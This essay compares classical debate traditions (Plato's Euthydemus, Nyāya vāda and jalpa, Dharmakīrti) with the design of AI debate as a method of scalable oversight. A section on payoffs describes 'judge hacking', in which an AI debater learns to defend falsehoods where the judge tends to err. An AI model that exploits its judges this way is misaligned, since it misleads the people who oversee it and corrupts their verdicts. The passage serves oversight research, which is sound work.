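# Debating for truth and debating to win: the classical traditions and the design of AI debates

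## Debating for truth and debating to win

In a debate, two sides defend incompatible answers to the same question, and each tries to show that the other is wrong. Philosophers, lawyers, monks and students have argued this way for well over two thousand years, and since 2018 researchers have tried to use debates between AI systems to settle questions that people cannot easily check for themselves. Most debates end with a winner, and the participants usually hope that the winning answer is true, but it may not be. In a truth-seeking debate, the rules and rewards help reveal which claim is true. Eristic argument, to use Plato's word, aims at victory, or the appearance of it, whether or not the winning claim is true.

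Suppose forty people in a village have fallen ill. A doctor claims that the well made them ill, and an engineer questions her. He asks whether everyone who fell ill drank from the well, and she says yes. She also tells him that the household at the mill takes its water from a spring, and that two sons there fell ill. Her answers now seem to clash, since she has said that all the sick drank from the well, but two of them live in a house that does not use it. The engineer then asks whether the sons came into the village that week. The doctor does not know, so they walk to the mill and learn that both sons drank at the well on market day. Her claim stands, and the evidence for it is now better. If the sons had stayed at home, she would have had to give up the claim or look for a second cause.

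Now suppose both of them are trying to win, with the neighbours watching. The engineer asks the same three questions, but he knows about market day and doesn't mention it. The doctor sees where the third question leads and says that the sons were not really ill, although she treated them both. The engineer reminds the crowd of the treatment and announces that she has contradicted herself twice. The neighbours laugh, and the village keeps drinking from the well.

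The three questions are the same in both versions, so a reader who saw only those lines could not tell which debate was under way. The players choose their moves differently. When they are trying to find out the truth, the doctor grants whatever she believes, and the engineer asks the question that might rescue her claim. When they are trying to win, she grants whatever looks harmless, and he stops asking questions when it suits him. The contradiction depends on confusing the water a household takes with the water a person drinks, a confusion the engineer clears up in the first version and exploits in the second.

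The engineer attacks the claim in both versions, so opposition itself is not the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes arguing to learn from arguing to win, and recounts the view of John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill that beliefs improve most when people who truly disagree challenge each other. On that view, opponents cooperate by being critical. A truth-seeker also cannot ignore persuasion, since a true claim that convinces nobody leaves the well open. But the same entry is cautious about how often argument improves beliefs in practice, because people discredit the source of an unwelcome argument and groups sometimes become more extreme after discussing an issue. The rules matter partly because good intentions on both sides do not guarantee a good result.

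### The parts of a debate

The doctor's claim about the well is the *thesis*, the claim that one side defends. She is the *answerer*, who defends it by answering questions, and the engineer is the *questioner*, who attacks it by asking them. Argument by question and answer is called *dialectic*, though Plato uses the word only for the kind that seeks truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Argument and Argumentation*, the questioner in the Greek form of the game first has to get a thesis from the answerer, and it must be something that one can affirm or deny, so "What is knowledge?" can't be the starting point.

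A *refutation* is an argument that concludes with the contradictory of the thesis, the claim that is true exactly when the thesis is false. In dialectic, the answerer has granted its premises. According to *The Aristotelian elenchus*, Aristotle also requires the premises to be reputable opinions. But reputable opinions can be false, and an answerer can grant too much. So a refutation establishes with certainty only that the thesis and the granted premises are inconsistent, not which of them to reject.

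The *burden of proof* is the duty to give reasons or else lose. It arises in ordinary conversation when somebody makes a claim and somebody else asks for support. Who bears it can decide a case on its own. Suppose the sons have left the district and nobody can question them. If the doctor must show that the well is dangerous, she may fail, and the well stays open. But the well may close on the same evidence if the engineer has to show that it is safe, because he may fail too.

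The *judge* is whoever decides which side has won. Many debates have no separate judge, because the answerer's own admission decides the outcome or the bystanders decide it by applauding. A judge who knows as much as the debaters hardly needs the debate. Judging is difficult when, as is usual, the judge knows less than the debaters and has to work from what they choose to bring up.

### Seven traditions

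Several societies developed rules, manuals and training for such exchanges. The approximate dates below mark when each practice or its main text took shape. Debate itself is usually older. In India, for example, it predates the Nyāya manual by many centuries.

| Tradition | Period | Setting | Typical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5th–4th century BCE | Athens, its public life and philosophical schools | A questioner tries to refute an answerer's thesis |
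| Mohist | Late 4th to mid-3rd century BCE | China in the Warring States period | Dispute over whether a name fits a thing |
| Nyāya | Manual widely available by 150 CE | India, among rival Brahmanical, Buddhist and Jain schools | Separate kinds of debate for truth and for victory |
| Rabbinic | Mishnah about 200 CE; Babylonian Talmud about the 6th century | Study houses in Palestine and Babylonia | Opposed rulings on points of law, with the reasons for each |
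| Islamic | From the early centuries of Islam (7th century onward) | Theology, law and philosophy | *Jadal*, disputation with its own body of theory |
| Scholastic | At its height from the 12th century | Monasteries, then universities, of Latin Europe | Arguments for and against, then a master's solution |
| Tibetan | From about the 12th century | Buddhist monasteries | A standing challenger questions a seated defender |

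The seven traditions did not all develop independently. The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from 750, sponsored the translation of Aristotle into Arabic, although Islamic theology and law had their own accounts of argument. Latin disputation also drew on Greek methods, and Tibetan monasteries adopted the logic of Indian Buddhists. When a Greek rule reappears in a medieval university, this may be evidence of inheritance more than evidence that the rule works. The Mohist texts are more likely to be independent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohist Canons* dates them only a little after Plato and Aristotle, and no comparable line of translation connects them with Athens.

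The Mohists, followers of a Chinese movement that took a close interest in disputation (*biàn*), defined victory in their canon on the subject. In the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "Winning in biàn is fitting the thing." If one person calls an animal an ox and another calls it a non-ox, the two descriptions cannot both fit, so at least one of them fails. Few debaters today would accept this definition, under which nobody can win with a false claim, however well they argue for it. The definition also leaves open who checks the animal. In practice somebody has to decide whether it is an ox, and that person can be mistaken, so a debater who wants the prize will care about the decision.

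### What a reward for winning does

How much damage this causes depends on how often the judge is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them true, and the debater knows which. The winner gets one point and the loser gets nothing. When the two sides defend different answers, the judge picks the true one with probability *q*. A debater then wins with probability *q* by defending the truth and 1 − *q* by defending the falsehood. Defending the truth therefore earns *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 more points on average, which is positive only if *q* is greater than one half.

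| Wins in 100 debates against an opponent on the other side | Judge right 70% of the time | Judge right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Debater chooses the true side | 70 | 40 |
| Debater chooses the false side | 30 | 60 |
| A coin assigns the side | 50 | 50 |

A debater wins 40 more debates in every hundred by being honest when the first judge decides, but 20 fewer when the second does. The debater's character and the prize are the same in both columns.

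The opponent can make the same calculation. If both debaters may choose a side, and two debaters on the same side split the wins evenly, then each does better before the 70% judge by defending the true answer, whatever the other does. Out of 100 debates, a debater who defends it wins 50 instead of 30 if the opponent also defends it, and 70 instead of 50 if the opponent does not. Both therefore defend the true answer, and the judge hears only that side. Before the 40% judge, the same reasoning leads both to defend the false answer, so the judge never hears the true one defended. Free choice thus magnifies the effect of the judge's accuracy, whether the judge is usually right or usually wrong.

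When a coin assigns the sides, debaters can't choose which side to argue, and each can expect to win 50 debates in a hundred under either judge. The true answer always has a defender, which protects the village with the bad judge from the worst outcome. Under the good judge, half of the speeches now argue for a falsehood, and the verdict is right 70% of the time, whereas free choice would have produced the truth every time. The verdict now depends on how well the judge can tell the true side from the false one when both want to win. The debaters still aren't seeking the truth, because each gains by persuading the judge by whatever means will work.

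This arithmetic makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the debater knows the answer. A debater who identifies the true side only 80% of the time, and defends the side they believe is true before a judge who is right 70% of the time, wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of debates. Defending the side they believe is false would win 38%, so the advantage of honesty shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24.

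The second, more important assumption is that the judge is equally accurate on every question. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. A debater who can recognise the questions the judge is bad at will defend the falsehood on those and the truth on the others. Against an opponent who takes the other side, this debater will win 75% of debates, while one who always defends the truth would win 70%. A debater who studies the judge's mistakes can therefore exploit even a judge with a good average. In research on AI debate, learning to win by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right is called *judge hacking*. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, list prior beliefs, intuitions and biases among the weaknesses that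 an advanced system might learn to exploit.

### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, three researchers at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by debate in 2018. *AI safety via debate* describes a zero-sum game in which two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of either point, only to follow one line of objection and reply until neither side can add anything that would change the verdict. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because the switch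 concedes that Bali beat Alaska. Irving, Christiano and Amodei grant that this would be unnatural among people who are learning from each other, and the doctor at the well was right to be ready to change her mind. The debates are for training, and a trained system can give its answer without one. Both systems may choose what to defend, and may even defend the same answer, so neither is assigned to fool the judge.

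All of this depends on a premise about judges, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. They hope it does because a lie has to agree with all the facts around it, while the opponent needs only one that does not fit. A liar who passes off a cat's green eye as a blade of grass, for example, must explain why the green stops above and below it. In payoff terms, the premise is that *q* stays above one half even when both debaters are much more capable than the judge. To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one expert argues unopposed for one answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) give the consultant the correct answer half of the time, at random, so a judge who believed every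 consultant would also be right half of the time. They let the judge ask questions, and they double the consultant's space so that each round holds as much argument as a round of debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of a common way of training AI systems, in which people rate a system's answers and the system learns to produce whatever they rate highly, true or not.

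## Plato's signs that a debate aims at victory

The Athenian philosopher Plato (about 428–348 BCE) wrote nearly all of his works as conversations, and in most of them his teacher Socrates asks the questions. In several, Plato tries to separate dialectic from eristic. One of these is the comedy *Euthydemus*, in which two ageing brothers, Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, appear before a crowd in an Athenian gymnasium. They once taught fighting in armour and courtroom speaking. Now they are sophists, travelling teachers who charge fees, and they promise to teach virtue faster than anyone else. Socrates tells his friend Crito that they can refute any argument, true or false (272b, in the numbering that modern translations print in the margin). He asks the brothers to persuade a boy named Cleinias to pursue wisdom, and they begin to question the boy.

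### Three tricks

Euthydemus asks the boy Cleinias whether the wise or the ignorant learn. Before he answers, Dionysodorus whispers to Socrates that Cleinias will be refuted whichever answer he gives. Cleinias says the wise. Euthydemus replies that pupils do not yet know what they are learning, and that people who do not know are not wise, so it is the ignorant who learn. The brothers' followers cheer. Dionysodorus immediately asks which boys learn a piece when the writing master dictates it. Cleinias admits that the wise ones do, which reverses the conclusion Euthydemus has just drawn.

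A second round goes the same way. Cleinias says that people learn what they do not know. Euthydemus points out that a dictated piece consists of letters and that Cleinias knows all his letters, so he must learn what he knows. Dionysodorus then argues against his brother that to learn is to receive knowledge, and that nobody receives what he already has.

Socrates stops the brothers before a third round and explains the trick (277e–278b). The Greek verb for learning, *manthanein*, can mean either acquiring new knowledge or using knowledge one already has to follow something. In each refutation, the brothers use whichever sense suits them. They also shift the meaning of "wise" between being quick to learn and already knowing the lesson, and they treat knowing every letter as if it were knowing the piece the letters spell. Socrates compares them to people who pull away a stool as someone sits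 down. He says a person could master all such tricks and be no wiser about how things are.

When a questioner defeats both of two answers that cover all the possibilities, a listener can tell that at least one of the arguments is faulty, even without finding the ambiguity. One of the answers must be true, and any argument against it must contain a false premise or a bad step.

Later Euthydemus sets out to prove that Socrates knows everything (295b–296d). He asks whether Socrates knows what he knows by means of something. Socrates asks whether he means the soul, and Euthydemus scolds him for asking a question when it is his turn to answer. Socrates asks what happens if he takes the words in a different sense from the one Euthydemus intends, and Euthydemus says he is content with an answer that misses the point. From then on Euthydemus objects to every qualification. When Socrates says that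 he always knows by this means, whenever he knows, he has to withdraw the "whenever". When he says that he knows by it everything that he knows, Euthydemus complains about the added "that he knows". Euthydemus concludes that Socrates always knows everything, and did so before heaven and earth existed.

Socrates granted that, for anything at all, if he knows it, he knows it by his soul. This leaves open how much he knows. Euthydemus drops the condition and keeps the rest, as if "whenever it rains, the roof leaks" meant that the roof always leaks.

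The third trick is brief (298d–e). Ctesippus, a young admirer of Cleinias, owns a dog that has puppies. Dionysodorus gets him to agree that the dog is a father and that the dog is his. Dionysodorus concludes that the dog is Ctesippus's father, that the puppies are his brothers, and that he beats his father when he beats the dog. A father is always the father of somebody in particular. This dog is the father of the puppies and the property of Ctesippus, and Dionysodorus uses the word "yours" to confuse the two relations. By the same reasoning, a landlord whose tenant is a teacher would be the tenant's pupil. Nobody present believes the conclusion, yet the brothers go on to the next question instead of going back over the steps to find the mistake, as a truth-seeker would.

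### How the brothers behave when an answer goes against them

A listener with no training in logic could notice other signs. When the brothers claim to know everything, Ctesippus asks each of them how many teeth the other has, so that the company can count and check. They refuse to answer (294c–d). When they maintain that nobody can be mistaken, Socrates asks what they have come to teach, then, and reminds them that they promised to teach virtue. Dionysodorus calls him an old dotard for remembering what they said at first (287b). Scolnicov, in *Plato's Euthydemus*, observes that Dionysodorus considers each argument in isolation and feels free to disown what he said before.

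The plainest sign comes when Dionysodorus slips and his brother Euthydemus rebukes him for hurting their case, without claiming that his answer is false. Socrates, who by the brothers' argument knows everything, asks where he learned that good men are unjust. Dionysodorus sensibly answers that he learned it nowhere. He blushes when Euthydemus tells him that he is spoiling the argument, because there is now something that Socrates does not know (297a).

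Socrates also questions Cleinias. According to Scolnicov, the answerer in a sophistic interrogation cannot alter the course of the argument, whereas each Socratic question makes him choose which direction it takes. Socrates suggests that the art of writing speeches might make people happy. Cleinias rejects this because some speechwriters cannot use the speeches they write. Socrates then suggests generalship, and Cleinias rejects that too, because generals hand over captured cities to politicians, much as quail hunters hand over their birds to the keepers. The search fails, but Cleinias has redirected it twice. Scolnicov thinks that this kind of impasse prompts the answerer to investigate further, while the sophists' victim despairs of inquiry. Plato invented both sides of this contrast, however, and Crito does not believe that Cleinias answered so well (290e).

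### Plato's rules for conversation

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates defines shape as the one thing that always accompanies colour, and Meno asks what he would say to somebody who did not know what colour was (75c–d). Socrates replies that if the questioner were eristic, he would say that he had made his statement and that the questioner had to refute it. With a friend he would answer more mildly, in a way "more suited to dialectic", giving a true answer built from things the friend admits to knowing. So he starts again from the idea of a limit, which Meno understands. The eristic reply assigns the burden of proof fairly, but it would not help Meno understand shape.

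In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates tells the orator Gorgias that disputes usually end with each side taking correction for spite, both trading insults, and the bystanders annoyed with themselves for having listened (457c–e). He then says that he is as glad to be refuted as to refute someone else. He even considers being refuted the greater benefit, since it is better to lose a false belief of one's own than to rid another person of one (458a). If Gorgias does not feel the same way, Socrates is willing to drop the discussion.

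In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates, speaking for the dead sophist Protagoras, says that it is unjust to mix up a contest with a conversation (167d–168b). This rule allows contests, provided that everyone knows they are in one. In a contest a speaker may joke and trip up the opponent, but in a conversation he should help the other person to his feet and point out only the mistakes that are that person's own. People treated this way blame themselves for their confusion and turn to philosophy, while those who are not come to hate it.

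In the *Republic*, Socrates says that many people fall into wrangling against their will and without noticing, because they fix on a word instead of dividing the subject into kinds (454a). His example is the argument that men and women have different natures and must therefore do different work. By that reasoning, if bald men make shoes, long-haired men must not. Only differences that bear on the work count. Plato connects this failure with *antilogic*, the practice of opposing any given argument with a contrary one. A person can use antilogic to test a claim, but it becomes eristic when the arguer wants only to contradict.

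In the *Republic*, Plato reserves dialectic for selected people of about thirty, because the young treat argument as a game and tug at everyone nearby like puppies (537e–539d). After winning and losing many such contests, they stop believing what they believed before, and philosophy gets a bad name. Ctesippus, in the *Euthydemus*, is slight evidence for this worry, since within one conversation he is beating the two brothers with their own tricks. The *Phaedo* describes a similar danger for adults (89d–91c). Someone who trusts people without judgement and is repeatedly betrayed ends up hating everyone, and someone who trusts arguments in the same way ends up hating argument. Socrates advises such a person to blame his own lack of skill. On the day of his execution, he also admits that he may be arguing for victory himself, because he would like the soul to be immortal. He asks his friends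 to resist him with every argument they have unless they think he is right.

### Socrates under the same test

Socrates does not always keep these rules himself. In the *Euthydemus* he gets Cleinias to agree that skilled pilots are, as a general rule, the luckiest at sea. A few lines later he concludes that whoever has wisdom needs no good luck at all (279e–280b). He has dropped the words "as a general rule", although a storm can sink even the best pilot. Euthydemus soon forces the same kind of omission on Socrates.

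Socrates also poses a dilemma to Dionysodorus, who holds that nobody makes mistakes but has accused him of misusing a word. Socrates asks whether his use of the word was a mistake. If it was not, Dionysodorus cannot refute him, and if it was, then people do make mistakes (287e–288a). The dilemma is fair because Socrates argues only that neither answer helps someone who holds that thesis, not that both answers are false.

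Socrates' last argument in the dialogue is harder to defend. A writer of courtroom speeches has told Crito that the display was worthless. Socrates responds that such writers stand between philosophy and politics, and that anything between two good things with different aims is worse than either at what each is for. Swanson, in *Socratic Dialectic between Philosophy and Politics in Euthydemus 305e5-306d1*, asks whether a spork is worse than a spoon or a fork at getting food to the mouth. She grants that the argument looks unsound. Myles Burnyeat took it as a parody of the brothers. Swanson replies that Socrates is serious and is turning the speechwriters' own plausible reasoning against them for Crito's benefit. On her reading, though, he still argues from a premise he does not believe.

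Scholars disagree about how well Plato understood fallacies. In *Plato's Euthydemus*, Chance (1992) recounts that Richard Robinson doubted whether Plato had any theoretical grasp of fallacy, and that Rosamond Sprague answered that he used fallacies deliberately. Since specialists who have the whole text cannot agree on whether a bad argument is a mistake or deliberate, a judge at a live debate should be slow to infer dishonesty from a bad argument alone.

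The outward form of a debate does not show whether it aims at victory. In the *Sophist* (225a–226a), Plato defines eristic by repeated division. He separates fighting with words from fighting with bodies, then private argument by question and answer from long public speeches, and then skilled argument about justice and other general matters from unskilled quarrels over contracts. He calls the skilled kind eristic, and those who make money from it sophists. But Socrates also argued about justice in private, by question and answer. On this scheme only the fee distinguishes him from the sophist, and Plato dismisses those who argue at their own expense as chatterers. The answerer's feelings do not show a debate's aim either. Meno complains that Socrates has numbed his soul and tongue like a torpedo fish, which sounds very much like what the brothers Euthydemus and Dionysodorus did to Cleinias.

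Chance notes that Isocrates, who ran a rival school in Athens, repeatedly tried to attach the label "eristic" to followers of Socrates and to Plato himself, and that by then anyone could use it as a term of abuse. The word "sophist" had a similar history. According to *The Many and Conflicting Meanings of Σοφιστής*, Plato, Xenophon and Aristotle won a struggle over its definition, and later readers took their usage for historical fact. The labels that Plato and Isocrates used are therefore equally weak evidence against their targets, and what matters is the conduct each man could point to.

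Alexander Nehamas, a historian of philosophy, holds that dialectic and eristic differ in purpose, not method. This fits the evidence about Socrates well, since he and the brothers both refute people from their own answers. But the distinction is hard for a judge to apply, because a judge sees the moves and has to guess at the purposes. Purpose also cannot be the only difference if, as Plato says in the *Republic*, people wrangle while sincerely believing they are having a conversation.

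Still, people's purpose affects what they do when the true answer differs from the winning one, as when the engineer at the well kept quiet about market day. Most of the useful signs in the *Euthydemus* come from such moments. An outsider can observe these signs, but each resembles some innocent behavior.

| What an outsider can observe | Where the brothers do it | When it proves little |
|---|---|---|
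| The questioner forbids a distinction that bears on the point | 295b–296d | The answerer is using distinctions to dodge a plain question |
| A debater will not answer for an earlier statement | 287b | The debater openly withdraws it and gives a reason |
| A debater refuses an easy check | 294c–d | The check would not settle the question |
| The questioner defeats both possible answers | 275d–277c | The answerer's own thesis rules out both |
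| A debater objects to an answer only because it loses | 297a | The objector has grounds for thinking it false |

Plato's account also includes signs that an outsider cannot observe. Nobody can see whether a debater is glad to lose a false belief, and anyone can claim to be. A transcript also does not record what a debater knew but withheld. The observable signs are therefore better for identifying a debater who wants to win than for confirming that one wants the truth. Ctesippus learned to imitate the brothers in one sitting, and a patient competitor could learn to imitate Socrates' courtesy too, at least until an important point depended on it.

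## Choosing among the three Nyāya kinds of debate

In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates objects to people who confuse a contest with a conversation. The philosophers of the Nyāya school in India gave each kind of debate its own name and rules, so a debater could choose which kind to join before speaking. Their manual, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, consists of very short statements called sūtras, which later members of the school explained in commentaries. *Vāda* is debate for the truth. *Jalpa* is debate for victory in which each side has its own thesis, while in *vitaṇḍā* one side tries to win by criticism alone.

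Sūtras 1.2.1–3 define the three kinds of debate. In vāda, two sides take up a thesis and a counter-thesis about the same thing. They argue from means of knowledge, such as perception and inference, and from suppositional reasoning, which works out what a claim would entail and compares the result with accepted facts. They set out their arguments in five steps and do not contradict settled doctrine. Jalpa allows all of this, and also quibbles over words, futile rejoinders based on irrelevant likenesses, and points of defeat, which are faults that lose the debate. Vitaṇḍā is jalpa in which one side does not establish a counter-thesis. These sūtras do not cover the debaters' aims or who should take part, so the first and last rows below draw on book 4 and the commentators.

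| | Vāda | Jalpa | Vitaṇḍā |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | To find out which claim is true | To win | To win |
| Permitted means | Means of knowledge and suppositional reasoning | The same, plus tricks | The same as in jalpa |
| Who defends a thesis | Both sides | Both sides | Only the side under attack |
| Who takes part | Teachers, students and other seekers who bear no ill will | Rivals | Rivals |

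The rules of jalpa permit tricks but don't require them, so a debater may argue honestly throughout. *Indian Logic* translates the word as "debate possibly dishonest", which is about right.

Keating (2021), in *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, gives the school's stock example of the five steps:

1. Thesis: there is fire on the mountain.
2. Reason: there is smoke on the mountain.
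3. Illustration: where there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen and unlike a lake.
4. Application: the mountain is like the kitchen and unlike the lake.
5. Conclusion: so there is fire on the mountain.

The illustration gives the argument most of its support, because it states a general rule and backs it with a case that neither side disputes. An opponent who has seen smoke without fire can attack the rule, and one who thinks the smoke is mist can attack the reason. The mountain cannot serve as its own illustration, since the debaters disagree about whether there is fire on it.

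Jayanta Bhaṭṭa, a ninth-century Nyāya philosopher, observes that two people who enter a vāda feeling certain may start to doubt halfway through, because each finds the other's reasons strong. They carry on until the doubt is gone. They must point out each other's slips, but a slip or a moment of embarrassment does not end the debate.

The manual also recommends friendly debate with pupils, teachers, fellow students and other distinguished people who seek the highest good, provided that they bear no ill will (4.2.47–48, though editions number these sūtras differently). Vātsyāyana explains that such talk ripens understanding by removing doubts, teaching people what they did not know and confirming what they had already concluded (quoted in Sanskrit in Prets 2003, *Parley, Reason and Rejoinder*). The next sūtra (4.2.49) lets someone who wants to learn take part without a counter-thesis, simply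 by asking. Preisendanz thinks this whole passage came from another work on debate, because it calls the friendly kind *saṃvāda* instead of *vāda*.

This list of partners leaves out the school's rivals, who are the people most likely to know what is wrong with its doctrines. If a debater meets rivals only in jalpa, he will hear their best objections mixed with tricks, and he will have a motive not to admit how strong those objections are. Keating argues that truth-seeking debate can still be adversarial, as long as both parties accept rational rules, and Jayanta imagined a vāda between members of opposed traditions.

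### Sizing up the opponent and the assembly

The *Caraka-saṃhitā*, an early medical treatise, gives more worldly advice, dividing discussion among physicians into friendly and hostile kinds (*Vimānasthāna* 8.16). In friendly discussion, a physician should ask and answer freely, without fearing defeat or gloating over a win (8.17). Hostile debate can also help someone who wants to learn. In Sasaki's translation, in *Dharmakīrti’s Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*, a teacher who would reveal his secrets only gradually to a devoted pupil blurts them out in one breath when he is excited and wants to win (8.15). Rivalry makes people disclose what helps them, but it also makes them hide what does not, as with the engineer who kept quiet about market day.

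Before a hostile debate, the physician should assess both his opponent and the assembly. An assembly may be learned or ignorant, and friendly, neutral or prejudiced (8.20). He should not debate before a prejudiced assembly, however learned it is. He may debate before an ignorant one if it is friendly or neutral and the opponent is unskilled, obscure and disliked by important people. He can then string together long, tangled quotations, mock the opponent repeatedly, gesture to the audience and leave no gap for a reply. If the opponent challenges him, he can tell the man to go away and study for another year. Some people recommend the same methods against a superior opponent, but according to the treatise, the wise do not.

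The physician should also come to an understanding with the assembly beforehand (8.25). He should then pretend that the jury will set the subject and the rules independently, according to Prets (2000) in *Theories of Debate, Proof and Counter-Proof in the Early Indian Dialectical Tradition*. More than a physician's reputation could be at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic in Classical Indian Philosophy* describes assemblies of experts that met to deliberate on administrative, legal and religious matters.

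This advice is useful to an honest debater mainly as a warning. A friendly but ignorant assembly is the easiest to win over and the least able to tell who is right, so a victory there is poor evidence for the winning claim. Nyāya writers use the word *vāda* for truth-seeking debate, whereas the *Caraka-saṃhitā* uses it for hostile debate and makes *jalpa* and *vitaṇḍā* its two forms (8.28).

### Thorns around a seedling

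The *Nyāya-sūtra* justifies jalpa and vitaṇḍā by comparing them to a fence of thorny branches around sprouting seeds, which stand for a person's grasp of the truth (4.2.50). Vātsyāyana, who wrote his commentary in the second half of the fifth century, says that these kinds of debate are for people who are working towards the truth but do not yet know it and still have faults. He accepts that they argue from a desire to win, but says they should do so to defend knowledge, not for profit, honour or fame.

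In his commentary, translated by Ganganatha Jha as *Nyaya-Bhasya*, Vātsyāyana also considers the objection that a quibble cannot support a thesis because it only attacks. He replies that real proofs support the thesis, while such tricks protect those proofs by warding off attacks. Uddyotakara, a commentator of the following century, objected to this explanation, but he still defended combative debate and agreed that it was for people who had not yet reached the truth.

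The weakness of this defence is that tricks protect false doctrines as well as true ones. Suppose a pupil has learned ten doctrines, eight true and two false, and a clever rival attacks all ten with objections that the pupil cannot answer. If he gives up every doctrine he cannot defend, he loses eight truths to get rid of two errors, but if he deflects every objection with a quibble, he keeps the errors too. By Vātsyāyana's own account, the pupil does not yet know the truth, so he cannot use tricks to defend only the true doctrines. He would do better to admit that he has no answer, keep the doctrines provisionally and take the objections to his teacher, which is what vāda is for.

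A debater cannot wait to consult a teacher when somebody is about to act on the outcome. Jayanta allows a dispassionate person to use jalpa or vitaṇḍā on some occasions, to reassure honest people whom fraudulent reasoners have frightened. Vācaspati Miśra, a later commentator, describes a man who attacks the scriptures with bad arguments in front of the rulers on whom the people depend. The defender cannot think of the proper reply quickly enough. Keating's essay *For the Indian philosopher Vācaspati Miśra, the only debates worth having aim at truth* explains that the winner at a royal court might influence whether a religion was established by decree. Because the defender cannot wait and the harm falls on people who are not in the room, the case for tricks is much stronger here than in the pupil's situation.

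The seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti rejects any such licence in his *Vādanyāya*. Good people, he says, do not teach others to boast or to humiliate an opponent. He answers the objection that tricks are necessary to protect the truth by saying that one should then also protect it with fingernails, slaps and weapons, or by setting the opponent on fire. He argues that protecting the truth takes a sound proof and the refutation of unsound ones. Harassing the opponent cannot replace these, and the learned do not need it once they have them. He therefore redefines victory so that the proponent wins by explaining the truth for the benefit of others, and the opponent wins by pointing out a real fault and so removing a misunderstanding. He revises the points of defeat to match.

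Dharmakīrti's comparison with violence refutes the claim that protecting the truth justifies whatever works. It is less effective against Vācaspati, who could reply that a quibble injures nobody and that the other side is free to expose it. He also needs only to stop a decree, and a trick may do that without establishing anything. Dharmakīrti's better argument is that if the opponent fails to understand a good argument, at least the others present should not be misled. A king who falls for the defender's quibble has been misled, even if he reaches the right decision, and the next fraud at court can use the same quibble on him. If the king sees through it, he may conclude that the scriptures have no better defence.

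Sudo (2021) notes that Buddhist theorists generally accepted only vāda. An early Buddhist manual, the *Upāyahṛdaya*, nevertheless uses the same image of thorns, placing them around mango trees. Its author says that he wrote it to protect the Buddha's teaching, and that people who understand debate can tell good arguments from deceptive ones. The thorns stand for knowledge of debate, which lets a student recognise a trick without having to use one. Sasaki suggests that the *Nyāya-sūtra* took the image from this manual or that both took it from an earlier text.

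Later Nyāya writers made some concessions to the Buddhists. Bhāsarvajña accepts that seekers of liberation should learn about debate for victory in order to avoid it. But if someone who wants to win provokes a dispassionate person and will not let him withdraw, the dispassionate person may fight back for the benefit of others. Without the thorns, Bhāsarvajña says, animals such as the Buddhists would eat the sprout. Sasaki detects Dharmakīrti's influence in the appeal to other people's benefit and in the absence of any wish to win. Bhāsarvajña changed the motive that a debater must have, but he still allows the tricks. A judge could have forbidden those, but cannot inspect a debater's motive.

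There is little direct evidence on whether a debater can use tricks and stay dispassionate. Prets notes that no example of an actual debate survives from the early period. But Jayanta wrote a satirical play, *Much Ado about Religion*, in which a young defender of the Vedas named Saṅkarṣaṇa challenges a Buddhist monk, Dharmottara. The onlookers agree to judge only if the two hold a vāda, without tricks, envy, harsh words or frowns. Saṅkarṣaṇa has already announced that he wants to humiliate the enemies of the Veda.

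Saṅkarṣaṇa begins with a good objection. The monk holds that everything that exists lasts only for a moment, so he has no undisputed example to offer, as the kitchen was for smoke and fire. The monk replies that a permanent thing could not produce effects either one after another or all at once, so only momentary things can exist. But Saṅkarṣaṇa also sneers, calls the monk a fool and talks for so long that the judges tell him to stop. Their companions nearly start fighting. When the monk falls silent, the judges, who share Saṅkarṣaṇa's loyalty to the Vedas, take his silence for agreement. Keating concludes that the victor looks more like a practitioner of vitaṇḍā than a seeker of truth. The scene is fiction, but Jayanta also sided with the Vedas, so he had little reason to make their champion look worse than such debaters were.

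### The critic with no thesis

Keating classifies the exchange as vitaṇḍā because Saṅkarṣaṇa attacks the monk's claims without arguing at length for an alternative. The *Nyāya-sūtra* treats vitaṇḍā as a variety of jalpa and therefore permits tricks in it. But declining to defend a thesis is not dishonest in itself. An engineer can honestly tell the doctor that her evidence against the well is too weak without knowing what made the villagers ill.

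Vātsyāyana doubts that anyone can argue without a thesis. In his comment on the manual's first sūtra (1.1.1), he asks a critic who claims to have no thesis what his purpose is. If the critic states a purpose and stands by it, he has a thesis. If he disowns that purpose, he is neither an ordinary person nor an inquirer. A critic who says that he only wants to reveal the faults in another person's view accepts that someone can reveal faults, that someone else can come to know them, and that there is a means of knowing them. If he does not accept what his own sentences mean, he is babbling.

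This argument shows that a critic is committed to something, but not that he is committed to the opposite of the claim he attacks. Commenting on 1.2.3, Vātsyāyana himself says only that the critic has a view but does not try to establish it. Vācaspati adds that the critic expects his own view to follow once the opposing view has been defeated. That expectation is justified only if there is no third view and the critic has shown the opposing view to be false, not merely unproved.

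Vātsyāyana's charge is more serious for someone who criticizes every claim. The Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna, usually dated to about the second century, held that all things are empty, meaning that nothing has a nature independent of other things. In his *Vigrahavyāvartanī*, an opponent replies that the statement "all things are empty" is then empty too and so cannot refute anything. Nāgārjuna answers that a cart is empty in this sense and still carries wood (verse 22). He then says that the fault would be his if he had a thesis, but that he has no thesis (verse 29).

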